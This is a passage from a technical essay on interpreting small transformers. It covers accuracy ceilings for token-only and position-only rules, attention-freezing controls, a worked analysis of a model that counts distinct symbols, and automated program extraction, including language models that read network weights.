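$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid f(X))\big] = H\big(Y \mid f(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P \,\|\, q)\big].$$

Here $H(Y \mid f(X))$ is the conditional entropy, the average of $-\log P(Y \mid f(X))$. The term $D$ measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when they match, so the lowest, and therefore best, log loss the rule can reach is $H(Y \mid f(X))$.

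Information about the input can improve the best possible log loss without improving the best possible accuracy. Suppose the answer is 1 on 60% of inputs, and a feature splits the inputs into two equal halves, where the answer is 1 on 70% of one half and 50% of the other. The best accuracy with the feature is still 60%, because no answer is right more often than 1 in either half. The best log loss falls from 0.673 to 0.652 (in natural logarithms). A model that had learned the feature could therefore have a lower log loss than any constant prediction without being more accurate than the best one.

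The formula for $C(f)$ covers every rule that has access to $f(X)$, whatever it does with it. Sometimes the class of interest is narrower. The rule "copy the token at position $k$" has access to the token $t_k$, but may only repeat it. The ceiling for this class is

$$\max_k P(t_k = Y),$$

and it can be lower than the ceiling for rules that read one position and may then give any answer. A researcher who reports a "position-only ceiling" should therefore state which class it belongs to.

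### Four letters and a repeat

We can compute these numbers for a small version of the induction task. The input is the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in random order, followed by a repeat of the letter in one of the first three positions. The target is the letter that followed the repeated letter the first time. For example, the sequence *c a d b a* has target *d*. There are 24 orders and three letters to repeat in each, which gives 72 equally likely inputs.

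A token-only rule can determine which letter occurs twice. If it is *a*, there are 18 possible inputs, and the answer is *b* on six of them, *c* on six and *d* on six, so the best rule gets six right. The same holds for the other letters, so the token-only ceiling is 24 of 72, or 1/3, and the log-loss floor is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. A rule that uses only the position index, which is always 5, must give the same answer every time, so it scores 1/4 and its log-loss floor is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

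The answer is equally often at position 2, 3 or 4, so copying any one of these positions scores 1/3, the highest score possible by copying. Copying position 1 scores 0 because the first letter is never the answer. But a rule that reads position 1 and can output any letter scores 1/3 by outputting one of the other three letters.

Another rule combines a fixed preference among positions with one exclusion. It outputs the letter at position 2, or the letter at position 3 if position 2 holds the current letter. The table shows what each rule outputs for the order *c a d b*, for which the correct answers are *a*, *d* and *b*.

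| Rule | *c a d b c* | *c a d b a* | *c a d b d* | Correct, of all 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* | 18 |
| Next letter of the alphabet after the repeated one (*a* after *d*) | *d* | *b* | *a* | 24 |
| Copy position 2 | *a* | *a* | *a* | 24 |
| Position 2, or position 3 if 2 holds the current letter | *a* | *d* | *a* | 48 |
| Separate entry for each position | *a* | *d* | *b* | 72 |
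| Induction | *a* | *d* | *b* | 72 |

The rule with the exclusion scores 2/3, twice the maximum for token-only rules or for copying. No other ranking of positions does better. The top-ranked position is correct only if the repeated letter first appeared just before it, and the rule uses the second-ranked position only if the repeated letter first appeared in the top-ranked one.

A one-layer model with a single head can carry out this rule without matching any tokens. On every input, the head gives position 2 a weight of 0.5, position 3 a weight of 0.3, position 4 a weight of 0.1 and the other two 0.05 each, and adds each weight to the logit of the token at that position. The direct path from the current token to the output subtracts 1 from that token's logit. On *c a d b a*, the logits are then 0.05 for *c*, −0.45 for *a*, 0.3 for *d* and 0.1 for *b*, so the model correctly answers *d*. Beating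 both the best token-only score and the best position-only score therefore doesn't show that a model searches for the earlier occurrence of the current letter.

The rule with separate entries does check for an earlier copy of the current letter, using three instructions: if position 1 holds the current letter, answer with the letter at position 2; if position 2 holds it, answer with the letter at position 3; if position 3 holds it, answer with the letter at position 4. On these 72 inputs, the rule always gives the same answer as induction. On a six-letter input where the earlier copy is at position 4 or 5, none of the instructions would apply.

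Longer inputs also make the crude rules much weaker. With $n$ letters, the best token-only and copying rules each score $1/(n-1)$, and the ranking rule with its exclusion scores $2/(n-1)$. For $n = 20$, these scores are 5.3% and 10.5%. A researcher who does this calculation before training would not choose the four-letter version, where a rule with fixed attention already scores 67%.

If any model scores above $C(f)$, its answers cannot be a function of $f(X)$ alone, however the model works inside. The score does not show what else the model uses or how. A score at or below $C(f)$ does not show that the answers depend on $f(X)$ alone. For example, a model that did induction on a quarter of the inputs and got all the others wrong would score 25%, below the token-only ceiling, even though it uses far more information than a token-only rule can.

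Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, compare a model's accuracy with a proven ceiling as well as with chance. They modify a single attention layer so that its queries, its keys or both also carry the change from the previous position. Modifying the keys gives each position a trace of the token before it, as a previous-token head would, and this version reached 94.9% on induction. They prove that with modified queries alone, accuracy cannot exceed $1/(T-2)$ for a context of length $T$. Random guessing among $T-1$ positions scores $1/(T-1)$, so any above-chance result within this limit would require no more than ruling out one position. The query-only version scored below chance. Together, the two results are good evidence that the keys have to carry information about the previous token.

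### When the ceiling is 100%

Some tasks make a control useless. Suppose the input is ten symbols, each drawn at random from an alphabet of ten, and the target is the number of distinct symbols. The answer doesn't depend on order, so the correct rule is a token-only rule and the token-only ceiling is 100%. No model can exceed that ceiling, so a transformer's failure to do so is not evidence about how it works.

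The ceiling for constant answers is more useful. There are 5,880 ways to divide ten positions into seven non-empty sets and 604,800 ways to give each set its own symbol, so the chance of exactly seven distinct symbols is

$$\frac{5{,}880 \times 604{,}800}{10^{10}} \approx 35.6\%.$$

Always answering 7 scores 35.6%, because 7 is the most common count (6 is close, at 34.5%). If inputs are sampled so that every count from 1 to 10 is equally frequent, the best constant answer scores 10%. A ceiling is therefore meaningful only for the distribution used to test the model. A model with 30% accuracy would do worse than the best constant answer on the first distribution, but three times as well on the second.

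Leaving out one position gives a control that a model can fail. Suppose a rule uses only nine of the ten symbols, and those nine include $d$ distinct ones. The tenth repeats one of them with probability $d/10$ and is new otherwise, so the best accuracy is the larger of $d/10$ and $1-d/10$. Averaged over uniformly sampled inputs, this is 62.1%, whichever position is left out. A model that scores 95% on such inputs must therefore use all ten symbols, although it could use them in many different ways.

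A rule that uses only tokens can also score 100% on the name-completion task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Each of the task's 60 inputs contains one of six names once and another twice, and the answer is the name that occurs once. Always giving the same name scores 1/6. A rule that uses which two names occur, but not how often, scores 1/2. Copying the name at a fixed position also scores 1/2, because the answer is the first name in half of the inputs and the second in the other half.

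Two of the study's weaker models matched the best rules with limited information. A model with no attention layer gave each of the six names a probability of about 16.7%. A model with one layer and one head gave about half to each of the two names in the input. The one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly, but the same architecture trained without position vectors reached only about 70%.

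### Computed, estimated and trained values

That 70% is a trained baseline, the score of a model trained with limited information. The token-only ceiling is 100%, because the tokens alone determine the answer on every input. Anyone who mistook the baseline for the ceiling would wrongly conclude from the other model's perfect score that it needs positions. The study suggests that position vectors make the task much easier to learn. It's also possible that such a small model cannot represent the token-only rule. Either way, a trained baseline shows what one training procedure achieved with one architecture, which can be well below what the information allows.

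In another case, the cause is certainly training. In 2026, researchers trained one-layer transformers to memorize random facts, each a pair of tokens with a random label. They compared three ways to combine the two tokens: ordinary learned attention, attention with equal weights, and a plain sum of two embeddings with a separate embedding table for each position. They searched for the largest number of facts each version could learn without error. In most configurations, the plain sum learned the most facts and learned attention the fewest. Learned attention can always reproduce equal weights, so its maximum capacity is at least as high. It learned fewer facts because it is harder to train, and its results also varied the most between runs.

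Ceilings estimated from a sample have the opposite fault, because they come out too high. The obvious estimate takes the most common answer among the sampled inputs in each group and counts how often it is correct on those same inputs. A group with one sampled input then scores 100% automatically. Suppose the answer is a coin flip that has nothing to do with $f(X)$, so that the true ceiling is 50%. The expected estimate depends on the number of sampled inputs per group:

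| Sampled inputs per group | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |

The number of groups grows quickly with input length and vocabulary size. Inputs of ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten form 92,378 groups when order is ignored, so a sample of 100,000 averages about one input per group. With so few inputs per group, estimates of $H(Y \mid f(X))$ come out too low.

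Overestimating the ceiling is a conservative error if the researcher wants to show that a model uses more than $f(X)$, but it does more harm if the researcher concludes that tokens alone nearly suffice for the task. To address this, the researcher can choose the answer for each group on one sample and score those choices on another. This gives the accuracy of one particular rule in the class, which on average cannot exceed the true ceiling. The two estimates therefore bracket the true ceiling, apart from sampling noise. Enumerating every input avoids the problem, and symmetry often makes this possible even for large input sets. For example, the 35.6% above is exact for ten billion inputs and takes only one line to calculate.

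The model's score has sampling error too. On 1,000 random inputs, a model with a true accuracy of 33% may well score 35%, so a two-point lead over a ceiling of 1/3 doesn't show that the model beats the ceiling.

### Freezing attention at its average

A researcher can also measure how much of a trained model's accuracy depends on attention that responds to the input. A first pass over the data records each head's attention pattern and averages it over all inputs. A second pass runs the model with these averages in place of the actual patterns, so that each head's attention depends only on position.

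In the four-letter task, this control distinguishes two of the rules in the table. The one-head model for the ranking rule has the same attention weights on every input, so freezing them at their average changes nothing, and the model still scores 2/3. An induction head attends to position 2, 3 or 4 depending on the input, and the average pattern gives each of them a weight of 1/3. If the head's output decides the answer, the letters at these positions tie, and breaking ties at random lowers accuracy from 100% to 1/3.

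No attention-only model with frozen patterns can get all 72 inputs right, however many heads or layers it has. With fixed patterns and no layer normalization, the logits are a sum of separate contributions from the five positions. If such a model made no errors, neither would its average over all 24 ways of renaming the letters. The averaged model treats all letters alike, so it can only rank the positions and raise or lower the current letter's logit. But position 2 must outrank position 4 when the repeated letter first appeared at position 1, and position 4 must outrank position 2 when it first appeared at position 3, so no single ranking works for both. A perfect score on this task is therefore enough by itself to prove that an attention-only model adapts its attention to the input.

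Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, worked out a case in which the average pattern is exactly the best fixed one. Their model has a single attention layer with one head and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The tokens are random Gaussian vectors, and in the main example there are only two per input. The model has to reproduce a target that mixes the tokens according to a matrix

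$$T(x) = (1-\omega)\,S(x) + \omega A,$$

where $S(x)$ is an attention pattern that depends on the tokens, $A$ is a fixed pattern and $\omega$ sets the balance. Cui and colleagues compare the attention model with a baseline that mixes the tokens by a fixed matrix $W$. The best choice is $W = \mathbb{E}[T(x)]$. For inputs of $L$ tokens whose coordinates all have variance $\sigma^2$, their formula for the remaining squared error reduces to

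$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(x)-\mathbb{E}[T(x)]\big\|^2 ,$$

which is the variance of the target pattern, up to a constant. It shrinks in proportion to $(1-\omega)^2$ as the fixed part takes over. In the high-dimensional limit that they study, training the baseline finds this optimum, so here the trained baseline and the computed bound coincide.

The attention model's solution with the lowest training loss depends on the ratio of training examples to embedding dimension. Below a threshold ratio, that solution attends partly by position and ignores the content that the target uses. Above the threshold, it attends by content. The attention model did worse than the fixed matrix while it relied on position. It overtook the fixed matrix only at a second threshold, which was at or above the first in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried.

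For these models, then, beating the position-only baseline reliably indicated attention to content. But losing to it doesn't prove that a model relies on position, because where the two thresholds differ, a model between them already attends by content and still loses to the baseline. The theory describes the minima of the training loss but doesn't predict which one training will reach. In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues started training close to the solutions they wanted to examine. Runs from random starting points could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere.

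A transformer from a public interpretability challenge shows how little a model's accuracy may depend on changes in its attention from input to input. The model has one layer, made up of attention and a feed-forward network. It reads two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by a fixed token, and outputs 0 or 1 according to a rule that contestants had to discover. The full model is right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible inputs. When two researchers froze each head's attention pattern at its average, the model was still right on 92.7%. They concluded that attention hardly matters to this model and that the model had mostly memorized the shape of the region where the answer is 1. They then analyzed the frozen version.

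After freezing, attention passes on a sum of one vector for each number, but this sum alone doesn't solve the task, because the feed-forward layer then combines two of its features roughly like a logical AND. The drop in accuracy from 98.6% to 92.7% is about 750 inputs. The researchers suspected that the variation in attention was noise that the full model had learned to correct for. The frozen model's errors lie near the thresholds of the two features, as this would predict, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive. Some of the lost accuracy may also arise because an average pattern can give later parts of a model inputs that never occur in normal operation.

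The fact-memorizing models support a similar conclusion. A plain sum did at least as well as attention, so attention was probably doing nothing important there beyond adding two vectors. Adding the feed-forward layer had by far the largest effect, increasing the number of facts memorized by 60% to 373%. With neither the feed-forward layer nor normalization, the three ways of combining the tokens did equally well.

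Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a theoretical reason not to extend such results to attention-only models. In their task, a one-layer transformer must recall the attribute for a given subject and relation, such as a person's birthplace. They prove that a small feed-forward network can pick the right attribute out of the subject's embedding, and that the model doesn't need this network if it has one attention head per relation and a slightly larger embedding. Removing the feed-forward layers can therefore change attention's role from delivering vectors to selecting the answer.

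### Scores that position cannot explain

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, predict from positions alone whether a model will work on longer inputs. For a task that requires each position to read from a particular place, they fit attention scores that depend only on position to the required places at length 20. They then extend the fitted scores to longer inputs and compute the share of new positions at which the score peaks in the right place. This share, the positional indicator, can be computed without training a transformer. Among models with one layer and one head, it perfectly separated the six combinations of task and position encoding that worked on longer inputs from the 29 that did not.

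For induction, the indicator is 0 under all five position encodings that Han and colleagues tested, because the place to read from depends on the tokens. Two-layer models with four heads per layer nevertheless learned the task. They were trained on lengths up to 20 and tested at length 60, where their accuracy was 84% with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and 43% with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Accuracy was 34% without any encoding, and 26% and 27% with two encodings of absolute position. All of these models have feed-forward layers.

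An indicator of 0 does not mean that position-only rules score 0. It measures whether a head reads from the right place, and a head can find the right token in the wrong place. The vocabulary has only twelve tokens. If the sequences are uniformly random and long, the rule "copy the token just before the current one" gives the correct induction output in three cases:

- The two tokens are the same, which happens with probability 1/12.
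- They differ, but the token two places back is the same as the current one (11/144).
- Neither holds, and the copied token equals the answer by luck (another 11/144).

Together these make 34/144, or 23.6%. Copying from any other fixed distance scores less.

One-layer models reached about 25% in training, roughly what this copying rule would achieve, so their score can be explained without supposing that they learned any part of induction. On long inputs, the two-layer models that scored 26% and 27% barely beat the copying rule, although they had scored at least 98% on the training lengths. The model with ALiBi scored 84%, far more than position-only copying can achieve, so it is safe to conclude that this model uses token content.

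The indicator can also be too low for the class it describes, because it scores only the set of attention scores that the fitting procedure found, which may not be the best possible set. A trained baseline has the same weakness. For example, Han and colleagues slowed down the rotations in RoPE and trained a model to copy the token three places back. The indicator was 0, but the model scored 88% at length 60, which they report as unexplained.

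*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) applies a similar test to whole theories of what transformers can do, comparing the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models. One of them, C-RASP, describes attention as counting. A position can count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition, but its attention cannot depend on comparing its own token with theirs. The theory predicts that *k*-hop induction is hard. In this task the model repeats the induction step *k* times, each time starting from the token it has just found. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that solved the task, even on inputs longer than those in training.

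This is good evidence that the models do more than count, but beating a computed ceiling would be stronger evidence. "Hard" here refers to how the size of the required program grows with length, and a large enough counting program could still give the right answers at any fixed length. Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that a task is easy. Many predictions that a task is easy rest on a hand-built solution that training may never find. Similarly, a trained model may not reach a ceiling of 100%, as the name-completion model without position vectors showed.

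## Working out the algorithm and stating it so that it can fail

A score above a ceiling does not show which procedure a model follows, so a researcher has to use the weights to work out a program that predicts the output for a given input. In a small attention-only transformer, a person can do this by hand, and there are now several ways to automate it.

### From weight tables to a program

The analysis starts with the QK and OV tables of each first-layer head. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to a whole row of the QK table changes nothing. Neither does adding a constant to a whole column of the OV table, because it moves every logit equally. It therefore helps to subtract each QK row's average and each OV column's average before looking for large entries.

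The size of the entries matters as well as their pattern. *Max of List* (2026), a puzzle from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, includes a one-layer attention-only model that finds the largest digit in a list. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model has a single head that copies what it attends to, and that the head's attention score rises by 3 from each digit to the next. In a list of one 9 and $m$ eights, the 9 gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+m)$ and the eights together get $m/(e^3+m)$, so the model answers 9 only when $m$ is below $e^3 \approx 20.1$. The description "the head attends to the largest digit" implies a correct answer on every list, but the tables imply that the model switches to 8 once there are 21 eights.

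If the model adds position vectors, the next step is to split the scores. In the first layer, the score between two positions has four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} = {} & t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j + t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}\, p_j \\
& + p_i^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j
\end{aligned}$$

A quick check is to run the model once with only token embeddings and once with only position vectors. This isolates the first and last parts but misses the two mixed ones. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* applies this check to a two-layer attention-only model distributed with the TransformerLens library. With only position vectors, one first-layer head attended almost entirely to the previous position. With only token embeddings, it attended almost entirely to the marker that begins every sequence. With both, it divided most of its attention between those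 two positions.

The position-only run also revealed an exception. From position 1, the head does not look back to position 0, where the marker normally is. When the author put the first copy of a repeated token at position 0, the model gave the correct continuation a probability of 0.0000072, against an average of 0.055 when that copy was at position 1. The author does not claim that the exception causes this failure, and suspects that the model never learned to work without the marker. Either way, the claim that the model does induction is false for sequences that start with the token to be matched.

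Replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs, and noting which answers change, shows whether that head matters. It is best to group the inputs by the symbols they contain first, because a head that handles one rare symbol barely affects overall accuracy, even if the model can't answer any input containing that symbol without that head.

Then trace composition. For each first-layer head $h$ and second-layer head $g$, three products show how $g$ could use what $h$ writes:

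| Composition | Table |
|---|---|
| Q: $h$ changes where $g$ attends from | $W_E^\top (W^h_{OV})^\top W^g_{QK} W_E$ |
| K: $h$ changes which positions $g$ finds | $W_E^\top W^g_{QK} W^h_{OV} W_E$ |
| V: $g$ passes on what $h$ wrote | $W_U W^g_{OV} W^h_{OV} W_E$ |

With four heads per layer, there are 48 such tables. A large entry shows that a connection exists, but the connection has an effect only if $h$ attends to the relevant token on actual inputs, so the researcher has to read the tables together with the attention patterns.

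The result should be a program with one line for each head, giving where the head reads and what it adds, and a final line that turns the total into an answer. The program must return an answer for every input in its scope, including inputs that lack the token a head usually attends to.

### A model that counts distinct symbols

Each month, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) releases the weights of a small trained network and invites people to work out its algorithm. In the May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the network's task was to count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The token-only ceiling for this task is 100%.

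The model has two layers of four attention heads each and a residual stream of 32 numbers. It has no position vectors or layer normalization. Its 22 tokens are the symbols *a* to *j*, a start marker (BOS), an end marker (ANS) where the model gives its answer, and ten tokens for the counts 1 to 10. The embedding and unembedding matrices hold 1,408 of the 9,600 parameters, and the eight heads hold the other 8,192. The model gets information about order only because each position can attend to itself and earlier positions but not later ones.

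*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* is one solver's account of this model, and there is no answer key to check it against.

Counting distinct symbols looks awkward for an attention head, because a head averages over positions and a symbol that occurs five times enters the average five times. A head can avoid this by scoring one symbol far above all others. Suppose *a* occurs $m$ times, and each of the $r$ other positions scores at least $\Delta$ less than *a*. The total weight on the copies of *a* is then at least

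$$\frac{m}{m + r\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

For one copy, ten other positions and $\Delta = 10$, this is 0.9995. In the first layer all copies of *a* carry the same vector, so the head detects whether *a* is present but writes practically the same thing for one copy as for five.

According to the solver, each first-layer head does this for two symbols. At ordinary positions, heads 0 to 3 attend to *a*, *h*, *d* and *g* respectively. At ANS, which has its own row in each QK table, they attend to *i*, *j*, *c* and *e*. The remaining two of the ten symbols, *b* and *f*, each have a second-layer head that attends to them directly.

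| Second-layer head | Symbols | How it registers them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *b* | Attends to *b* if present, otherwise to BOS |
| 1 | *f* | Attends to *f* if present, otherwise to *g*, *d* or *h* |
| 2 | *a*, *h*, *d*, *g* | Reads a position whose stream records which of the four have occurred |
| 3 | *c*, *e*, *i*, *j* | Attends less to BOS as more of the four occur |

In the first layer, *b* attends only to itself or BOS, and no other symbol attends to *b*. Its residual stream therefore stays distinctive, and second-layer head 0 can pick it out. This head writes a different output when it attends to *b* than when it attends to BOS, and the difference raises the answer by one.

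*f* works in a similar but less clean way. It gives 62% of its first-layer attention to itself and picks up some information about *a*, *h*, *d* and *g*. Head 2 never attends to *f*, so this information does not affect the count of those four. Head 1 attends to *f* when it is present, which again adds one.

The solver calls *a*, *h*, *d* and *g* anchors. Every position after an anchor attends to it with weight 1.000 in the corresponding first-layer head, except positions that hold *b*, *f* or ANS. The head writes the anchor's vector into the residual streams at those positions, so streams late in the sequence record every anchor so far. Head 2 attends more to positions that record more anchors, and adds one for each anchor recorded.

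When *c*, *e*, *i* or *j* is present, the first-layer heads add a vector for that symbol to the stream at ANS, the position that supplies the query for every second-layer head. Each of these four vectors points almost exactly opposite to the usual query and so weakens it. In head 3, the usual query directs attention to BOS, and the information the head copies from there favours low counts. The score for BOS is 19.2 with none of the four symbols present, and falls to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 with one, two, three and four. With less attention on BOS, the answer rises by about one per symbol.

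For the sequence *c a b a c h f c a c*, head 0 adds one for *b*, head 1 adds one for *f*, head 2 adds two for *a* and *h*, and head 3 adds one for *c*. The total is 5, which is correct.

The solver checked the grouping by replacing the output of each second-layer head with an average. Accuracy fell to 0% on inputs containing symbols from that head's group and stayed at 100% on inputs without them. The predicted count dropped by roughly the number of distinct symbols from the group.

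### What the solver's tests support

The account describes a program that counts the distinct symbols in each of four groups and adds the counts. The total is correct however the alphabet is divided. Agreement with a model that is always right therefore can't test the grouping, and only the account's statements about heads could turn out false.

The ablations could have shown the grouping to be wrong. If head 0 also counted *f*, removing the head would have lowered the answer by two on inputs with both symbols. The 100% figure, though, is weaker evidence than it looks. About 65% of random sequences contain *b*, so an average over random sequences would be closer to what head 0 writes when *b* is present, and the model would tend to overcount when *b* is absent. The reported pattern makes sense if the average came from inputs without the group's symbols. But on those inputs head 0 always attends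 to BOS, so its average output equals its actual output and accuracy can't fall. The evidence for the grouping is therefore the drop in accuracy on the other inputs.

The solver also forced head 2 to attend to particular positions. Accuracy was 100% when it attended to the last position that does not hold *b* or *f*, and 0.2% when it attended to the first such position. This is good evidence that late streams contain the record of anchors and that head 2 needs no other input. It does not show that head 2 attends to the last such position without this intervention. Sometimes it can't single out that position: if a sequence ends in *c c* after all four anchors have occurred, the streams at the two *c*'s contain the same vectors, so a model without position vectors has to give them equal weight. The evidence better fits the claim that head 2 reads a position that records every anchor.

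The solver attributes the isolation of *b* to its strongly negative key scores in the first layer, but this explanation is incomplete. Low scores in column *b* of the QK tables would explain why other symbols ignore *b*, but *b* attends to itself only if the entry in row *b*, column *b* is high relative to the other entries in that row. Printing the row would show whether it is.

The account also lacks a rule for some inputs. When *f* is absent, head 1 falls back on *g*, *d* or *h*, but 0.6% of random sequences contain none of these four symbols. Another 1,024 sequences consist only of *b* and *f*, which leaves head 2 without a position to read.

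The first symbol from the fourth group lowers the BOS score by 7.6 and each further one lowers it by about 2.7, yet each should add one to the answer. Softmax could even out this difference. If the model divides the scores by $\sqrt{8}$ (a common convention for heads with eight dimensions) and the other eleven positions score 0, the weight on BOS is 0.99, 0.85, 0.68, 0.46 and 0.25 for zero to four symbols, so it falls by similar amounts with each symbol.

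If this is how the head works, longer inputs should cause errors, because more positions draw attention away from BOS. With 21 other positions instead of eleven, the last weight would be 0.15. Less attention to BOS means a higher count, so the model should tend to overcount on long sequences that contain several of *c*, *e*, *i* and *j*, while the contribution of *b* should barely change. This would be a good test, since the model has no untrained position vectors that could affect the result. The solver does not report testing longer sequences or running the account as a separate program.

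### Programs extracted automatically

Huang and colleagues automate these steps for small transformers with feed-forward layers. To prune the RASP program translated from a model, they attach an adjustable gate to each connection. They train the gates to keep the program's predictions close to the model's with as few gates open as possible.

An input counts as a match only if the program and the model choose the same token at every scored position. For each model, Huang and colleagues kept the shortest program that reached their 90% threshold. The models had trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the comparison included inputs of up to 150.

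| Tasks | Model works on longer inputs | Successfully decompiled | Model fails on longer inputs | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as brackets nested at most four deep. For that language, the extracted program averages the tokens seen so far and compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows another opening bracket only while

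$$\text{openings} - \text{closings} < 4 \times \text{start markers}.$$

The program needs the start marker because an average contains only proportions, and the single marker in each string sets the scale. If the program is right, adding a second start marker should make the model accept brackets nested eight deep. This prediction does not follow from the claim that "the model tracks nesting depth". If the model still rejects those brackets, the inequality holds only for ordinary inputs.

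The method can fail when a linear operation cannot replace layer normalization, as happened with brackets nested at most three deep, or when the feed-forward layers do not split into simple functions. The distinct-symbols model has no layer normalization or feed-forward layers, so it would avoid both problems. Huang and colleagues take the failures on models that could not handle longer inputs as a sign that those models contain no short program. This is plausible but not proven, because the search could have missed one.

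A drawback of the 90% threshold is that a search for the shortest program above it is likely to discard mechanisms that matter on only a few percent of inputs. In the distinct-symbols model, it would probably discard whatever head 1 does on the 0.6% of sequences without *f*, *g*, *d* or *h*.

### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to constrain the model before training so that nobody has to reverse-engineer it. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced such models, called Transformer Programs, in 2023. The residual stream consists of separate named variables, each head follows an explicit matching rule, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table. During training, soft mixtures of choices gradually become single choices. A converter then writes the model out as Python code.

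In October 2026, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, examined these programs on nine tasks. Earlier work had reported the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues also counted the share of inputs on which the whole answer was correct, and some of the results look very different:

| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
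|---|---|---|
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

One program scored 100% on both measures and was still wrong. Its task was to label each symbol in a sequence with the number of times that symbol occurs. Given seven copies of 4, it output 6 at every position. Its code counted the copies correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had that answer. A random sequence of seven symbols drawn from six has only a 1 in 46,656 chance of being a single repeated symbol, so a test sample can easily miss this error.

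Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols. It failed on 42, each with a symbol that occurred six or seven times. The missing label can't explain the failures where a symbol occurred six times, because the label 6 was available. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every input correctly.

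Readable code did not always lead to an understanding of the algorithm. The program for ranking symbols by frequency has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position and found that one component had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the final score would have been 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445, so the program returned 4. Lee and colleagues explain individual errors this way but do not claim to have recovered the full ranking algorithm.

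The extracted program may also differ from the trained network. At one point in training on addition, the network with soft choices got 90.5% of answers completely right, while the program extracted from the same weights got 14.2%. Anyone making a claim about a Transformer Program therefore has to specify whether the claim describes the network or the extracted program.

### AI systems that read weights

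On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could work out from their weights what small networks do. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried one of the examples with a much smaller model.

The result closest to the procedure above concerns small character-level language models. Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the heads that copy earlier text, a method from Elhage and colleagues that the researchers had not mentioned to it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra could run Python code for this. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained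 on earlier experiments by people.

Goworek and colleagues also ran a test that meets the standard of a program with checkable outputs. They took a feed-forward network that plays the video game Breakout and asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate it into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network was already close to a program, since Astra had written it and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero.

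The same team trained networks on three new games, and Astra did less well on these. It worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work. In a game of hitting moles, it found all nine holes and named the game correctly in all three runs. But it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard data set with four vehicle classes and six animal classes, and then renumbered the outputs. Opus 5.5 still found that the vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named the classes by their usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. The same control would suit a small transformer. If one renames the tokens and asks again,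 a sound account should change only in the names it uses.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes a task in which AI systems must locate induction heads in transformers whose embeddings have been removed, without running the transformers. Across all ten reading tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. Systems with these scores are useful for suggesting where to look, but a list of induction heads is not yet a prediction of what a model will answer.

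### From a description to a claim

"This head detects *b*" could mean that second-layer head 0 attends to *b*, that its output changes when *b* is present, or that the model's answer depends on that change. Each could be true without the next. A more useful version of the claim would be:

*Take any sequence of ten symbols that contains b and at least one other symbol. Replace what second-layer head 0 writes at ANS with what it writes when it attends only to BOS. The model's answer falls by exactly one, however many times b occurs. If the sequence does not contain b, the answer stays the same.*

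The claim covers every sequence of ten symbols except the one made up entirely of *b*, because it would predict 0 for that sequence and the model has no token for 0. The replacement is the same vector for every input because BOS comes first and can attend only to itself. The predicted output is a specific number, so a single sequence with a different result refutes the claim.

If the count dropped by zero or two on a few sequences, the solver's finding that it drops by approximately the number of symbols in the group would still hold, but the stricter claim would be false.

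## Comparing the algorithm's predictions with the model on unseen inputs

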